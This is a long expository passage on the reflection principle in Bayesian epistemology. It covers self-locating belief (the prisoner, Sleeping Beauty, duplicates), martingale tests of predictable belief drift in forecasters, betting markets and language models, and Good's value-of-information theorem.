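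Spohn combines the two directions into a full reflection principle, under which a person should rely on whichever of the two credence functions she considers superior. If she expects to be worse placed tomorrow, she should keep today's opinion even supposing that tomorrow's will differ. This is also Christensen's answer about LSQ. The person herself judges which changes are improvements. Spohn wants to keep the principle separate from disputes about whether, for example, gut feelings and epiphanies improve our opinions.

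The full principle covers every change only if no change is neutral. Spohn finds it hard to imagine a neutral one. You may be firmly convinced today that you will be healthy next year, and then learn that you will wake up tomorrow equally convinced of the opposite without any new information. If so, you will regard that change as arbitrary and reject it. He thinks this is because truth is the only standard opinions have to meet. He grants that his argument isn't conclusive, and people who accept that the same evidence can support several views may not be persuaded by it.

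Many changes in opinion are partly for the better and partly for the worse. You might learn that you have a meeting with the president on Friday and also forget that you agreed to see the vice-president then. Spohn proposes to treat this as two changes, one after the other. But if you first forget something and then learn something else, you can't rely on your final opinion, because it lacks what you forgot, or on your original one, because it lacks what you have since learned. You need the opinion you would have reached if you had learned without forgetting, and Spohn has no general account of how to work it out. He sees the same difficulty when someone reasons carefully from good evidence and then hears that they may be suffering from lack of oxygen.

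The excitable coin-watcher, who should correct a later credence of 0.7 to 2/3, is a simple case of this kind. Briggs's Distorted Reflection gives the same correction, but the coin-watcher can calculate it only because she knows exactly how excitement affects her.

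## Losing track of the time or of who one is

A person can end up in a worse position to judge simply because time passes and she has no clock, even if she hasn't been drinking, forgotten anything or reasoned badly. She knows at six o'clock that it is six, but some hours later she may be unsure whether it is eleven or one, even if she remembers everything that has happened. Philosophers call beliefs such as "it is now six o'clock" or "I am the patient in bed 4" self-locating, because they concern the believer's own place in the world. Someone could know every fact about a day's trains, including the minute each one left, and still not know what time it is.

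Self-locating beliefs change in a way that conditionalization can't describe. Conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1, yet someone who is certain that it is six o'clock has to give up that certainty a minute later, even if she has learned nothing about the world. Spohn's earlier paper *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* therefore proposes two further rules for changes that come through our inner sense of time. Uncertainty about the time can also change a person's credences about the world, so we can't fully protect reflection by applying it only to propositions about the world.

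### The prisoner

Arntzenius's 2003 paper, the source of the Shangri-La story, also describes a prisoner in a cell without a clock. At 6 p.m. he knows the time, and he knows that the guard will turn off his light at midnight if a fair coin lands heads and leave it on all night if it lands tails. His credence in heads is 1/2. At 11:30 the light is on, but he has lost track of time and, going by his inner sense of it, thinks it equally likely to be before or after midnight.

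For simplicity, suppose he has narrowed the time to 11:30 or 12:30. Ignoring the light, he gives credence 1/4 to each of four possibilities: heads at 11:30, heads at 12:30, tails at 11:30 and tails at 12:30. The light would be off only in the case of heads at 12:30. Since it is on, he rules that case out and gives each of the others 1/3. His credence in heads is now 1/3, and his credence that it is 11:30 has risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

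He could work this out at 6 p.m., because the light will be on at 11:30 however the coin lands. So at 6 p.m. he is certain that his credence in heads will be 1/3 at 11:30, but he is right to keep his current credence at 1/2. Both the expectation and conditional forms of reflection fail.

The size of the drop depends on how well he keeps time. If q is his credence, ignoring the light, that midnight has not yet come, then his credence in heads with the light on is q/(1 + q). If he keeps perfect time, q = 1 and his credence does not drop. *Reflection and Disagreement* retells the story with a passenger who is 50 per cent confident that a train will ever come and sure that, if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After fifty-five minutes without a watch, her confidence has fallen to 40 per cent. By the same formula, she must then have been two-thirds confident, ignoring the empty track,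 that the hour was not yet up.

It is tempting to say that the prisoner should stay at 1/2, since a light that is on at 11:30 is no evidence about the coin. But he doesn't know that it is 11:30, and a light that is still on at 12:30 would prove that the coin had landed tails. His possible credences in heads look like this:

| | At 11:30 p.m. | At 12:30 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/3 (light on) | 1 (light off) |
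| Tails | 1/3 (light on) | 1/3 (light on) |

At 6 p.m. he expects his credence in heads to be 1/3 at 11:30, which is too low, and 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 at 12:30, which is too high. These average to 1/2, so he isn't biased against heads over the night as a whole. The violation appears only when we pick out one of the two times by a clock he can't see.

A bookie with a watch could sell the prisoner a ticket that pays one dollar on heads for 50 cents at 6 p.m. and buy it back for 33 cents at 11:30. But if the prisoner knew that the bookie always came at 11:30, he could work out the time from the visit and would again value the ticket at 50 cents. As in Shangri-La, the sure profit depends on the bookie knowing more than his customer.

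### Times that one can recognise

In *Stopping to Reflect* (2004), a reply to Arntzenius, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane diagnose the prisoner case using an idea from the theory of martingales. Suppose a gambler bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. He can decide to leave after his third win or his tenth toss, whichever comes first, because he will know when that moment arrives. Probability theorists call such a moment a stopping time. If he leaves then, his expected fortune equals the money he came with. "Just before my first loss" is not a stopping time, because he can't tell that a loss is coming. If he could leave then, he would be a dollar ahead on average, even though every bet was fair.

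For the prisoner, 11:30 is like the moment just before the first loss, because nothing in his cell marks it. Schervish and colleagues express this as a condition on credences. H_t is the proposition that the later time in question is t. That time is not a stopping time if, when it comes, the agent's credence in H_t is strictly between 0 and 1. At 11:30 the prisoner's credence that it is 11:30 is 2/3, so 11:30 is not a stopping time for him. If he had a clock, that credence would be 1, and his credence in heads would still be 1/2.

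Reflection therefore holds for an agent who conditionalizes, whose information only grows, and who will recognise the later time when it comes. The earlier derivation then applies, because each body of knowledge she might have at that time includes the fact that the time has come, and she will have exactly one of them. The prisoner at 11:30, however, can use only "the light is on now", which could also be true at 12:30.

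We can check this by giving him a moment that he can recognise without knowing the time. Suppose the guard will knock once, at either 11:30 or 12:30, depending on the toss of a second coin. At 6 p.m. the prisoner thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the light will be on when he hears the knock, which would make his credence in heads 1/3, and a 1/4 chance that it will be off, which would make it 1. His expected credence at the knock is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. The conditional form also holds, because the first coin lands heads in one of the three equally likely cases where the light is on at the knock.

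Recognising the time is sufficient for reflection, given the other conditions, but not always necessary. The prisoner's credence that his sister's birthday party went well should be the same at 11:30 as at 6 p.m., since neither the light nor the hour bears on it. Nikeghbali (2005) studies the general version of this point in *Non Stopping Times and Stopping Theorems*, characterising the martingales for which the usual stopping theorems still hold at a given random time that need not be a stopping time.

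Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* repairs the principle differently, so that it also covers times the agent won't recognise. The passenger's present credence should match the credence she expects to have in fifty-five minutes *given that exactly fifty-five minutes have passed*. The prisoner's later credence in heads given that it is 11:30 is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2, which matches his credence at 6 p.m. But his later self will act on his unconditional credence of 1/3. If someone offers him a ticket at 11:30 that pays one dollar on heads and costs 40 cents, he will turn down a bet that he thinks at 6 p.m. would be worth taking. He would do better to accept the offer in advance, at 6 p.m., than to leave the decision to his later self.

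Schervish and colleagues contend that a rational agent need not conditionalize, or satisfy reflection even at stopping times, which is close to Goldstein's view. Under their diagnosis, the requirement that information only grows must still explain why reflection fails in Shangri-La, because a traveller whose memories may have been replaced can recognise the moment when he enters the city.

### Sleeping Beauty

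In a better-known puzzle, how many times the person has to form an opinion depends on the coin. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. She knows the whole plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

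Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argues that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. She might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, because the two wakings feel the same to her and the same facts about the world hold on both. The two tails situations therefore deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, and so could toss the fair coin on Monday night. So "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" also deserve equal credence, and each of the three situations gets 1/3.

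People often support this answer by counting. In 100 runs of the experiment, about 50 wakings will follow heads and about 100 will follow tails, so about a third of the wakings follow heads. But the coin lands heads in about half of the runs, and someone who favours 1/2 can ask why we should count wakings rather than runs. Elga's two steps are more persuasive because they don't depend on what we count.

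If Elga is right, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads on Sunday and knows that it will be 1/3 on Monday. She will have learned nothing that rules out a possible world, since she already knew that she would wake on Monday. Her mind will also be working properly, since she doesn't take the drug until after the Monday waking. Elga therefore considers this a new kind of counterexample to reflection, one that defeats even a version restricted to people who receive no new information and suffer no mishap.

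Elga explains that the day has become relevant to the coin. On Monday her credence in heads is 1/2 conditional on its being Monday and 0 conditional on its being Tuesday. She gives Monday 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so her overall credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. By 2007 Elga had endorsed Terry Horgan's description of this change as a loss of information about the time. That is consistent with his earlier claim, because on Sunday she knew what day it was, and losing that knowledge doesn't alter which worlds she considers possible. The loss also makes her case similar to the prisoner's. She can't recognise Monday morning when it comes, so a principle limited to stopping times doesn't apply to it.

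### Lewis's answer and the Monday announcement

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 that Beauty should keep her credence of 1/2 in heads, because she gets no new evidence about the coin when she wakes. He agreed that the two tails situations are equally likely, so each gets 1/4. This seems to preserve the reflection principle, since her credence in heads is the same on Sunday and on Monday morning.

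But suppose the researchers then tell her that it is Monday. Tuesday drops out, and conditionalizing gives

P(heads given Monday) = 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Beauty is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis accepted this. He held that the announcement that it is Monday gives her evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it, and that this evidence is inadmissible, so she need not match her credence to the chance. But the evidence is odd, because a researcher at her bedside has known all along that it is Monday, knows every relevant fact that Beauty knows, and has a credence of 1/2 in heads.

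Lewis's answer also conflicts with reflection. If the researchers will make the Monday announcement however the coin lands, Beauty can foresee on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 2/3 after she hears it. She will easily recognise the announcement. On Elga's answer, her credence in heads after the announcement is 1/2, the same as on Sunday.

Other evidence can have the same effect as the announcement. Suppose the researchers will instead show her a red card at exactly one waking. After heads they will show it on Monday, and after tails they will toss a second coin to choose the day. On Elga's answer, the three possible situations are equally likely when she wakes, and she is certain to see the card in the heads situation but has a 1/2 chance of seeing it in each of the others. When she sees it, her credence in heads should be 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6), or 1/2. On Lewis's answer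 it should be 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8), or 2/3, although on Sunday she was certain that she would see the card once. So the foreseen change that looked like an objection to Elga's answer is absent at moments Beauty can recognise, while Lewis's answer produces foreseen changes at exactly those moments. Anyone who wants to keep reflection for recognisable times therefore has a reason to prefer 1/3.

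Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects Lewis's and Elga's answers and defends a hybrid that keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after the announcement. This matches the researcher's credence but appears to violate conditionalization, because if heads rules out Tuesday and she gives Tuesday any credence, learning that it is Monday ought to raise her credence in heads. According to *Bayesian Beauty*, philosophers have not reached general agreement, and every proposed solution creates some tension between Bayesian commitments. An online essay, *person moments make sense of anthropics*, argues that none of Arntzenius's cases requires any change of belief other than conditionalizing on evidence. The prisoner's calculation can be read this way, as starting with credences in four possible moments and ruling one out, but those starting credences are not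 the ones he had at 6 p.m.

### Copies

A clock would solve the prisoner's problem but wouldn't help someone who may have been copied. Suppose a woman goes to sleep knowing that, if a fair coin lands tails, a machine will build a perfect duplicate of her in an identical room. She and any duplicate wake at noon and can see a clock.

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, holds that someone who learns he has a duplicate should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. So, given tails, she should divide her credence equally between being the original and being the copy. This doesn't settle how likely tails is. The other step in Elga's Sleeping Beauty argument relied on the coin not having been tossed yet, but here it must be tossed before noon, because the toss decides whether there is a copy to wake. One could still argue that if she learned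 she was the original, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the original wakes either way. If so, her credence in heads at noon should be 1/3.

She can foresee this before she goes to sleep, and she will know when it is noon. Reflection fails because she has lost her certainty about who she is, rather than only gaining information. Elga's repaired principle covers the case by setting aside uncertainty about identity as well as about time. At noon, her credence in heads given that she is the original is 1/2, the same as her credence in heads the night before.

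But this requires a fact about which of the two is the original, and there may be no such fact in Hedden's example, where two copies replace a man. If one copy reads a letter that the other never sees, they will have different credences, and "my later credence" no longer refers to a single number that the man can defer to beforehand. On the time-slice view, he can defer to whichever copy will be better placed to judge. That advice works if he knows that there will be two copies. If the number of copies depends on the proposition he is unsure about, he also needs to know how to weigh the possibility of being one of several. This is again the question on which Elga and Lewis disagree. Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, constructs a standard probability space for observers whose existence and number depend on the outcome of the experiment, which at least allows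 a precise comparison of the rival answers.

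## Do the beliefs of people and language models drift predictably?

Memory replacement and duplication are rare, but many people may change their minds in predictable ways. Under the expectation form of the reflection principle, nobody should expect her own credence to rise or fall on average. So if we record many people's credences over time and find that credences of 0.8 fall on average, something has probably gone wrong. We can notice this without knowing what evidence they saw or what they should have concluded from it.

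In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a test of this kind from the martingale property of a conditionalizer's credences. The paper was published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021, but the figures below come from the 2019 version.

### How far a credence should move

Suppose a person's credence in some proposition is p today and will be q tomorrow. Augenblick and Rabin measure the movement as (q − p)², and the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p). Uncertainty is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and falls to 0 at a credence of 0 or 1. Multiplying out the terms gives

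(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left-hand side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The right-hand side has an expected value of 0, because she already knows p and, by the martingale property, her expectation of q is also p. The same is true of every later day, so over any period the expected total movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

If a credence starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1 when the truth comes out, uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0, so the expected total movement is 0.25, whatever evidence arrives on the way. If the truth comes out all at once, the movement is 0.5², or 0.25, whether the credence goes to 0 or 1. If the credence first goes to 0.75 or 0.25, that step is a movement of 0.0625. From 0.75, it has a 3/4 chance of rising to 1, which adds 0.0625, and a 1/4 chance of dropping to 0, which adds 0.5625. The second step adds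 0.1875 on average, and by symmetry it adds the same from 0.25, so the expected total is again 0.25.

The test adds up squares rather than plain distances because a rational credence that moved in very small steps could cover any distance. A large total is suspicious even in a single case. A rational credence that starts at 0.5 has at most a 5 per cent chance of a total above 5, since 5 per cent of 5 is already 0.25, the maximum expected total. A small total in a single case proves nothing. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and has an even chance of reaching election day without one. If he makes none, a rational observer's credence in his victory will rise from 0.5 to 1 in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost nothing.

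The formula also shows which errors the test detects. The right-hand side is positive when a credence moves towards 0.5, so people whose credences tend to return towards 0.5 show too much movement. Overreacting to new evidence and forgetting old evidence both have this effect. Underreacting, or reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks, usually produces too little movement. But when p is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 for every q, so a group in which everyone moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass the test even though the change was predictable.

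### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data. A ratio above 1 means too much movement for the reduction in uncertainty.

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement divided by reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| The Fangraphs algorithm on baseball games, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.931 |
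| Betfair prices during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 1.046 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20 per cent too much. Other researchers had recruited the 3,408 volunteers through scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni lists. They encouraged the volunteers to update their forecasts, but paid them for taking part and not for accuracy, so some may have answered carelessly. Random misreporting adds movement, because a forecast that is too high by accident tends to come down again. But it would explain the whole excess only if the reports of someone with a credence of 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly high. The same people also tended to show excess movement throughout the year. Among those who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between a person's excess in the first half of the year and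 in the second was 0.71.

Fangraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates a team's chance of winning from how often teams in similar positions won over the previous ten years or so. Its probabilities moved too little, possibly because the game has changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90 per cent of the time and now always win, the algorithm will still give them a 90 per cent chance, and that probability will always rise to 100 by the end of the game.

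The ratio was closest to 1 for prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, and it fell to 1.012 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. But a market price isn't any one person's credence, and individual errors may partly cancel out in the price.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. These errors push the ratio in opposite directions, so a group that receives both kinds of evidence could have a ratio close to 1 even if nobody in it updates correctly. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) found in a large randomized experiment that people's forecasts of a changing quantity overreacted to its most recent value, especially when the process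 was less persistent and the latest value was therefore a poorer guide to later ones.

### Language models

It isn't obvious that language models have credences to test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, including medical screening and the party game Werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers about a case predicted the other answers well. They conclude that it is useful to describe such models as having beliefs, and that the probabilities the models state measure those beliefs fairly well. They also found that these beliefs change while a model reasons.

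Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an early martingale test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found violations when models learned from examples in a prompt, though only on artificial tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answer the same question many times in a row with its earlier answers in view, and calculated its exact probability for each option. The model's own answers gave it no new evidence about the question, yet its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. The shift was much smaller when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given separately.

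Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient, since predictable rises and falls can cancel out.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for this sort of hidden pattern by asking whether a model's initial opinion predicts how its reasoning will change that opinion. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed claims from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the results:

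expected change in credence = a + M × initial credence.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be 0. If M is 0.1, the model's credence will rise by 0.05 more per step of reasoning on a question where it starts at 0.8 than on one where it starts at 0.3. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment. The score doesn't depend on the intercept a, so a model whose credences all rose by 0.1 would have a score of 0 but still violate the martingale property.

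When the models reasoned step by step in writing, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

In the forecasting tests, models also tended to be less accurate in set-ups where M was further from 0. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of about 0.04 was associated with forecasts worse than answering 50 per cent every time. This comparison between set-ups doesn't show that the drift caused the errors.

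Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite error in newer models. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 simulated research problems, such as finding the best ingredients and conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few experiments and saw the results. A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated how likely the tested model thought it was that each option belonged to the best combination.

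Errors in such estimates can make a rational subject look irrational. Suppose a subject's true credence is 0.4 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest and never changes, but every reading is randomly 0.1 too high or too low. A reading that is too high tends to be followed by a lower one, so M will be −0.5. Measured movement will also exceed the measured reduction in uncertainty by 0.02 at every step.

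After correcting both measures for this kind of noise, Akke and colleagues still found a negative M and excess movement at every step. The models overreacted to the experimental results, and their first update was about three times as large as later ones. The same thing happened when the prompt disguised the ingredients as things like cars and trees, so the overreaction didn't depend on what the models knew about chemistry. Such random noise can't explain the positive scores He and colleagues found, because it lowers M.

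The two findings are compatible. He and colleagues studied models that reasoned without gathering new evidence, while the models in the later experiments received new data in every round. A person can likewise talk herself further into an opinion while alone, then drop it as soon as she learns a surprising fact. But the models and tasks also differed, so we can't be sure that the new data explain the different results.

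### What passing or failing shows

Predictable drift in a group is evidence that its members violate the expectation form, but not proof, because the principle concerns what people expect and these tests measure what happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in each of many claims, only half of which are true, and will learn the truth about all of them. She expects her later credences to average 0.6, but they will average 0.5. An observer will see them drift even though she conditionalizes perfectly, because her initial credences were too high. Once she knows that only half of the claims were true, she can't keep a credence of 0.6 in the next claim of the same kind without violating the expectation form.

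A person whose credences drift may still be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 75 per cent of the claims she gives a credence of 0.75 are true. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who remembers only her latest piece of evidence. If she starts at 0.5 and takes a series of tests, each of which is right 75 per cent of the time, her credence after each test will be either 0.75 or 0.25, and these credences are well calibrated. But when she is at 0.75, the next test has only a 0.625 chance of pointing the same way, so her expected next credence is 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25, or about 0.56.

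The overconfident manager, who moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 when she should move to 0.6 or 0.4, passes the movement test if we record only those credences. Her movement is 0.09, and her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. Yet she violates the conditional form. To detect her overconfidence with the movement test, we have to follow her credence until she learns how the candidate performed. Her total movement then averages 0.37, when it should average 0.25.

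Passing doesn't show that someone is accurate either. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for several related forecasts at a single time and checked whether they fitted together. One of the checks is the expectation form for someone who is about to learn whether Q is true:

P(A) = P(A given Q) × P(Q) + P(A given not-Q) × P(not-Q).

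By one measure, OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 47 per cent of the sets of questions from forecasting sites and 45 per cent of those from news articles. An error counted as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its denial 0.6. But the check was an unreliable guide to accuracy. Across the models, the correlation between violations and forecasting error ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the measure. A forecaster can pass by answering 50 per cent to every question. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably make them more accurate.

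As Goldstein insisted, conditional forecasts also differ from later credences. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) describes a more direct test, which compares models' actual updates on evidence with those Bayes' theorem prescribes. Larger and more capable models made updates closer to the prescribed ones.

### Correcting for a known drift

Akke and colleagues explain the martingale property by saying that a rational agent who expected its best guess to rise would have raised it already. Raising the guess early makes sense only if the later guess deserves trust. Someone with records of how such questions turned out can check whether to correct the earlier guess or the later one.

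Suppose a forecaster looks back at 100 events, each of which she first gave a probability of 0.6. After an hour's thought, she had raised 60 of them to 0.9 and lowered the other 40 to 0.3, so her average had risen to 0.66. Only 60 of the events happened, so her first estimates were right on average. If 66 had happened, she would have had reason to start at 0.66 on such questions in future.

She could subtract 0.06 from all her later credences, which would turn 0.9 into 0.84 and 0.3 into 0.24. These average 0.6, so the expectation form would hold again. But suppose that 45 of the 60 events she put at 0.9 happened, and 15 of the 40 she put at 0.3. Then she should treat a later credence of 0.9 as 0.75 and one of 0.3 as 0.375. This correction, which Briggs's Distorted Reflection requires, restores the conditional form as well.

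We can compare her options by their average squared penalty on these questions:

| What she does | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.6 | 0.240 |
| Adopts her later credences as they are | 0.222 |
| Subtracts 0.06 from each | 0.218 |
| Corrects each one separately | 0.206 |

The hour of thought makes her more accurate despite the drift, and she gains much more by correcting each later credence separately than by removing the average drift. But this method requires known outcomes, which many of the disputed claims on ChangeMyView will never have. A reasoner who notices a drift on such claims can tell that its early and late credences conflict, but not which to correct.

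## Letting a later self decide: the value of information and total trust

A forecaster can correct her later credences only if she sees them before anyone acts on them. Often she can't, and she must either choose now or leave the choice to a later self, who will act on whatever credences she then has, without correcting their faults.

It seems like common sense to wait for free evidence before deciding. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that anyone who will conditionalize on the evidence should expect to do at least as well by waiting as by deciding now. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes an earlier version of the result in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

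### Good's theorem

Suppose a dealer offers the collector $40,000 for her painting and will keep the offer open until the laboratory has reported on the pigment. The painting is worth $100,000 if it is genuine and nothing if it isn't. With her earlier credences, and with values in thousands of dollars, her options are:

| | Match, genuine (0.24) | Match, not genuine (0.16) | No match, genuine (0.06) | No match, not genuine (0.54) | Expected value |
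|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the painting | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Sell it tonight | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Decide after the report | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 48 |

If she had to choose tonight, she would sell for 40. After a match, her credence that the painting is genuine will be 0.6, so it will be worth 60 to her and she will keep it. After a mismatch, it will be worth only 10, so she will sell. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48 to her, though there is a 0.16 chance that she will keep a worthless painting she could have sold.

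The general proof has three steps. Let E₁, ..., Eₙ be the possible reports, and let B be the best option by her present credences.

1. The expected value of B is the sum, over all the reports, of P(Eᵢ) times the expected value of B given Eᵢ.
2. If she learns Eᵢ, she will choose whichever option has the highest expected value given Eᵢ. That value is at least as high as the expected value of B given Eᵢ.
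3. Waiting is therefore at least as good as B for each report, and so it is at least as good overall.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country. Waiting brings no gain if the same option would be best after every report. If the dealer offered $70,000, the collector would sell regardless of what the laboratory found, so she could just as well sell tonight.

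Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem is false without its conditions. The evidence must be free, meaning that getting it must take no money or time and lose no opportunities. If the dealer might withdraw his offer overnight, the collector has to weigh that risk against the gain of 8.

The agent's values must also stay the same, and her later self must act on them. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who conditionalizes correctly and then picks the worst option available. The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize. A prisoner lacks this certainty if he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of what an experiment shows.

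Gathering the evidence must not affect the outcome either. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs the match, he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check, but the test has used it up.

The proof also weights each state of the world by her credence in that state, whichever option she takes. Evidential decision theory instead uses her credence in the state given that she takes the option, and Good's theorem can then fail. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because that is evidence that it is full. Skyrms lets her look inside it for free before she chooses. After looking, she would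 take both boxes whatever she saw, since that would bring her $1,000 more. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she would refuse to look. Knowledge can also be unwelcome when someone rewards or punishes an agent for how it would have responded to other news, as in counterfactual mugging.

### From the value of learning to reflection

Ramsey's version of the argument shows more clearly what the theorem depends on. If the collector has credence p that the painting is genuine, her best option is worth 40 or 100p, whichever is larger. Plotted against p, this value is flat up to a credence of 0.4 and then rises. The graph of the best option's value never bends downwards, because it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each option. A weighted average of two points on the graph is therefore never below it. Here the value is 40 at a credence of 0.1 and 60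 at 0.6, which gives a weighted average of 48, compared with 40 at her present credence of 0.3.

The calculation assumes that her later credences average out to her present one, and that she can take each later credence at face value when she estimates the value of the later choice. Skyrms shows that both assumptions follow from reflection. The theorem therefore doesn't require her to learn any particular proposition, and it also covers the collector who just looks at the painting for an hour. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, had extended Good's argument to a narrower case, in which evidence makes a proposition more probable without making it certain.

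Huttegger (2014), in *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, argues in the other direction. He derives reflection from the postulate that a genuine learning experience can't lead someone to make decisions that are foreseeably worse than those she could already have made. His *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) derives a martingale principle from the same idea when there are finitely many possibilities.

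The overconfident manager shows why the postulate leads to reflection. Her credence in A, that the candidate will do the job well, will be 0.8 or 0.2 after the interview, when it should be 0.6 or 0.4. Suppose that after the interview someone will offer her, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true, but only if her credence in A is 0.8. She will buy the ticket. But tonight, supposing that her credence will be 0.8, she values it at only 60 cents, so she would do better to refuse the offer in advance.

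The same method works whenever P(A given p_later(A) = r) differs from r. We offer the ticket at a price between the two numbers, and only if the later credence is r. The later self will then either buy a ticket that the present self thinks too expensive or refuse one that she thinks cheap. So someone who is sure that her later self will know its own credences can be willing to leave every possible decision to it only if she satisfies reflection. By Skyrms's argument, reflection is also enough.

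This gives reflection a more modest role than van Fraassen gave it, since someone who violates it can conclude only that there are decisions she shouldn't leave to her later self.

### A later self that doubts its own credences

The argument changes if the later self won't know what its credences are. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock, borrowed from Timothy Williamson, with an unmarked face and a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions. Someone who glances at it can't tell exactly where the hand is. If it points at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and if it points at 52, she learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. She will conditionalize on what she learns, so if the hand is at 53, she will give each of 52, 53 and 54 a credence of 1/3.

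Suppose that before she looks, someone offers her two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number and the other pays a dollar if it is at an even number. Her credence in each is 1/2, so she should buy neither. But if she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she considers possible will be even, so her credence in "even" will be 2/3 and she will buy the losing ticket. If the hand is at an even number, she will buy the ticket on "odd". She can foresee that she will lose 60 cents either way, so she should refuse to look.

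Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that many people will reject this description because they think we can always tell what our evidence is. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects to related uses of the example because an ideal agent may make random errors but not systematic ones. The clock-watcher's error about odd and even numbers is systematic.

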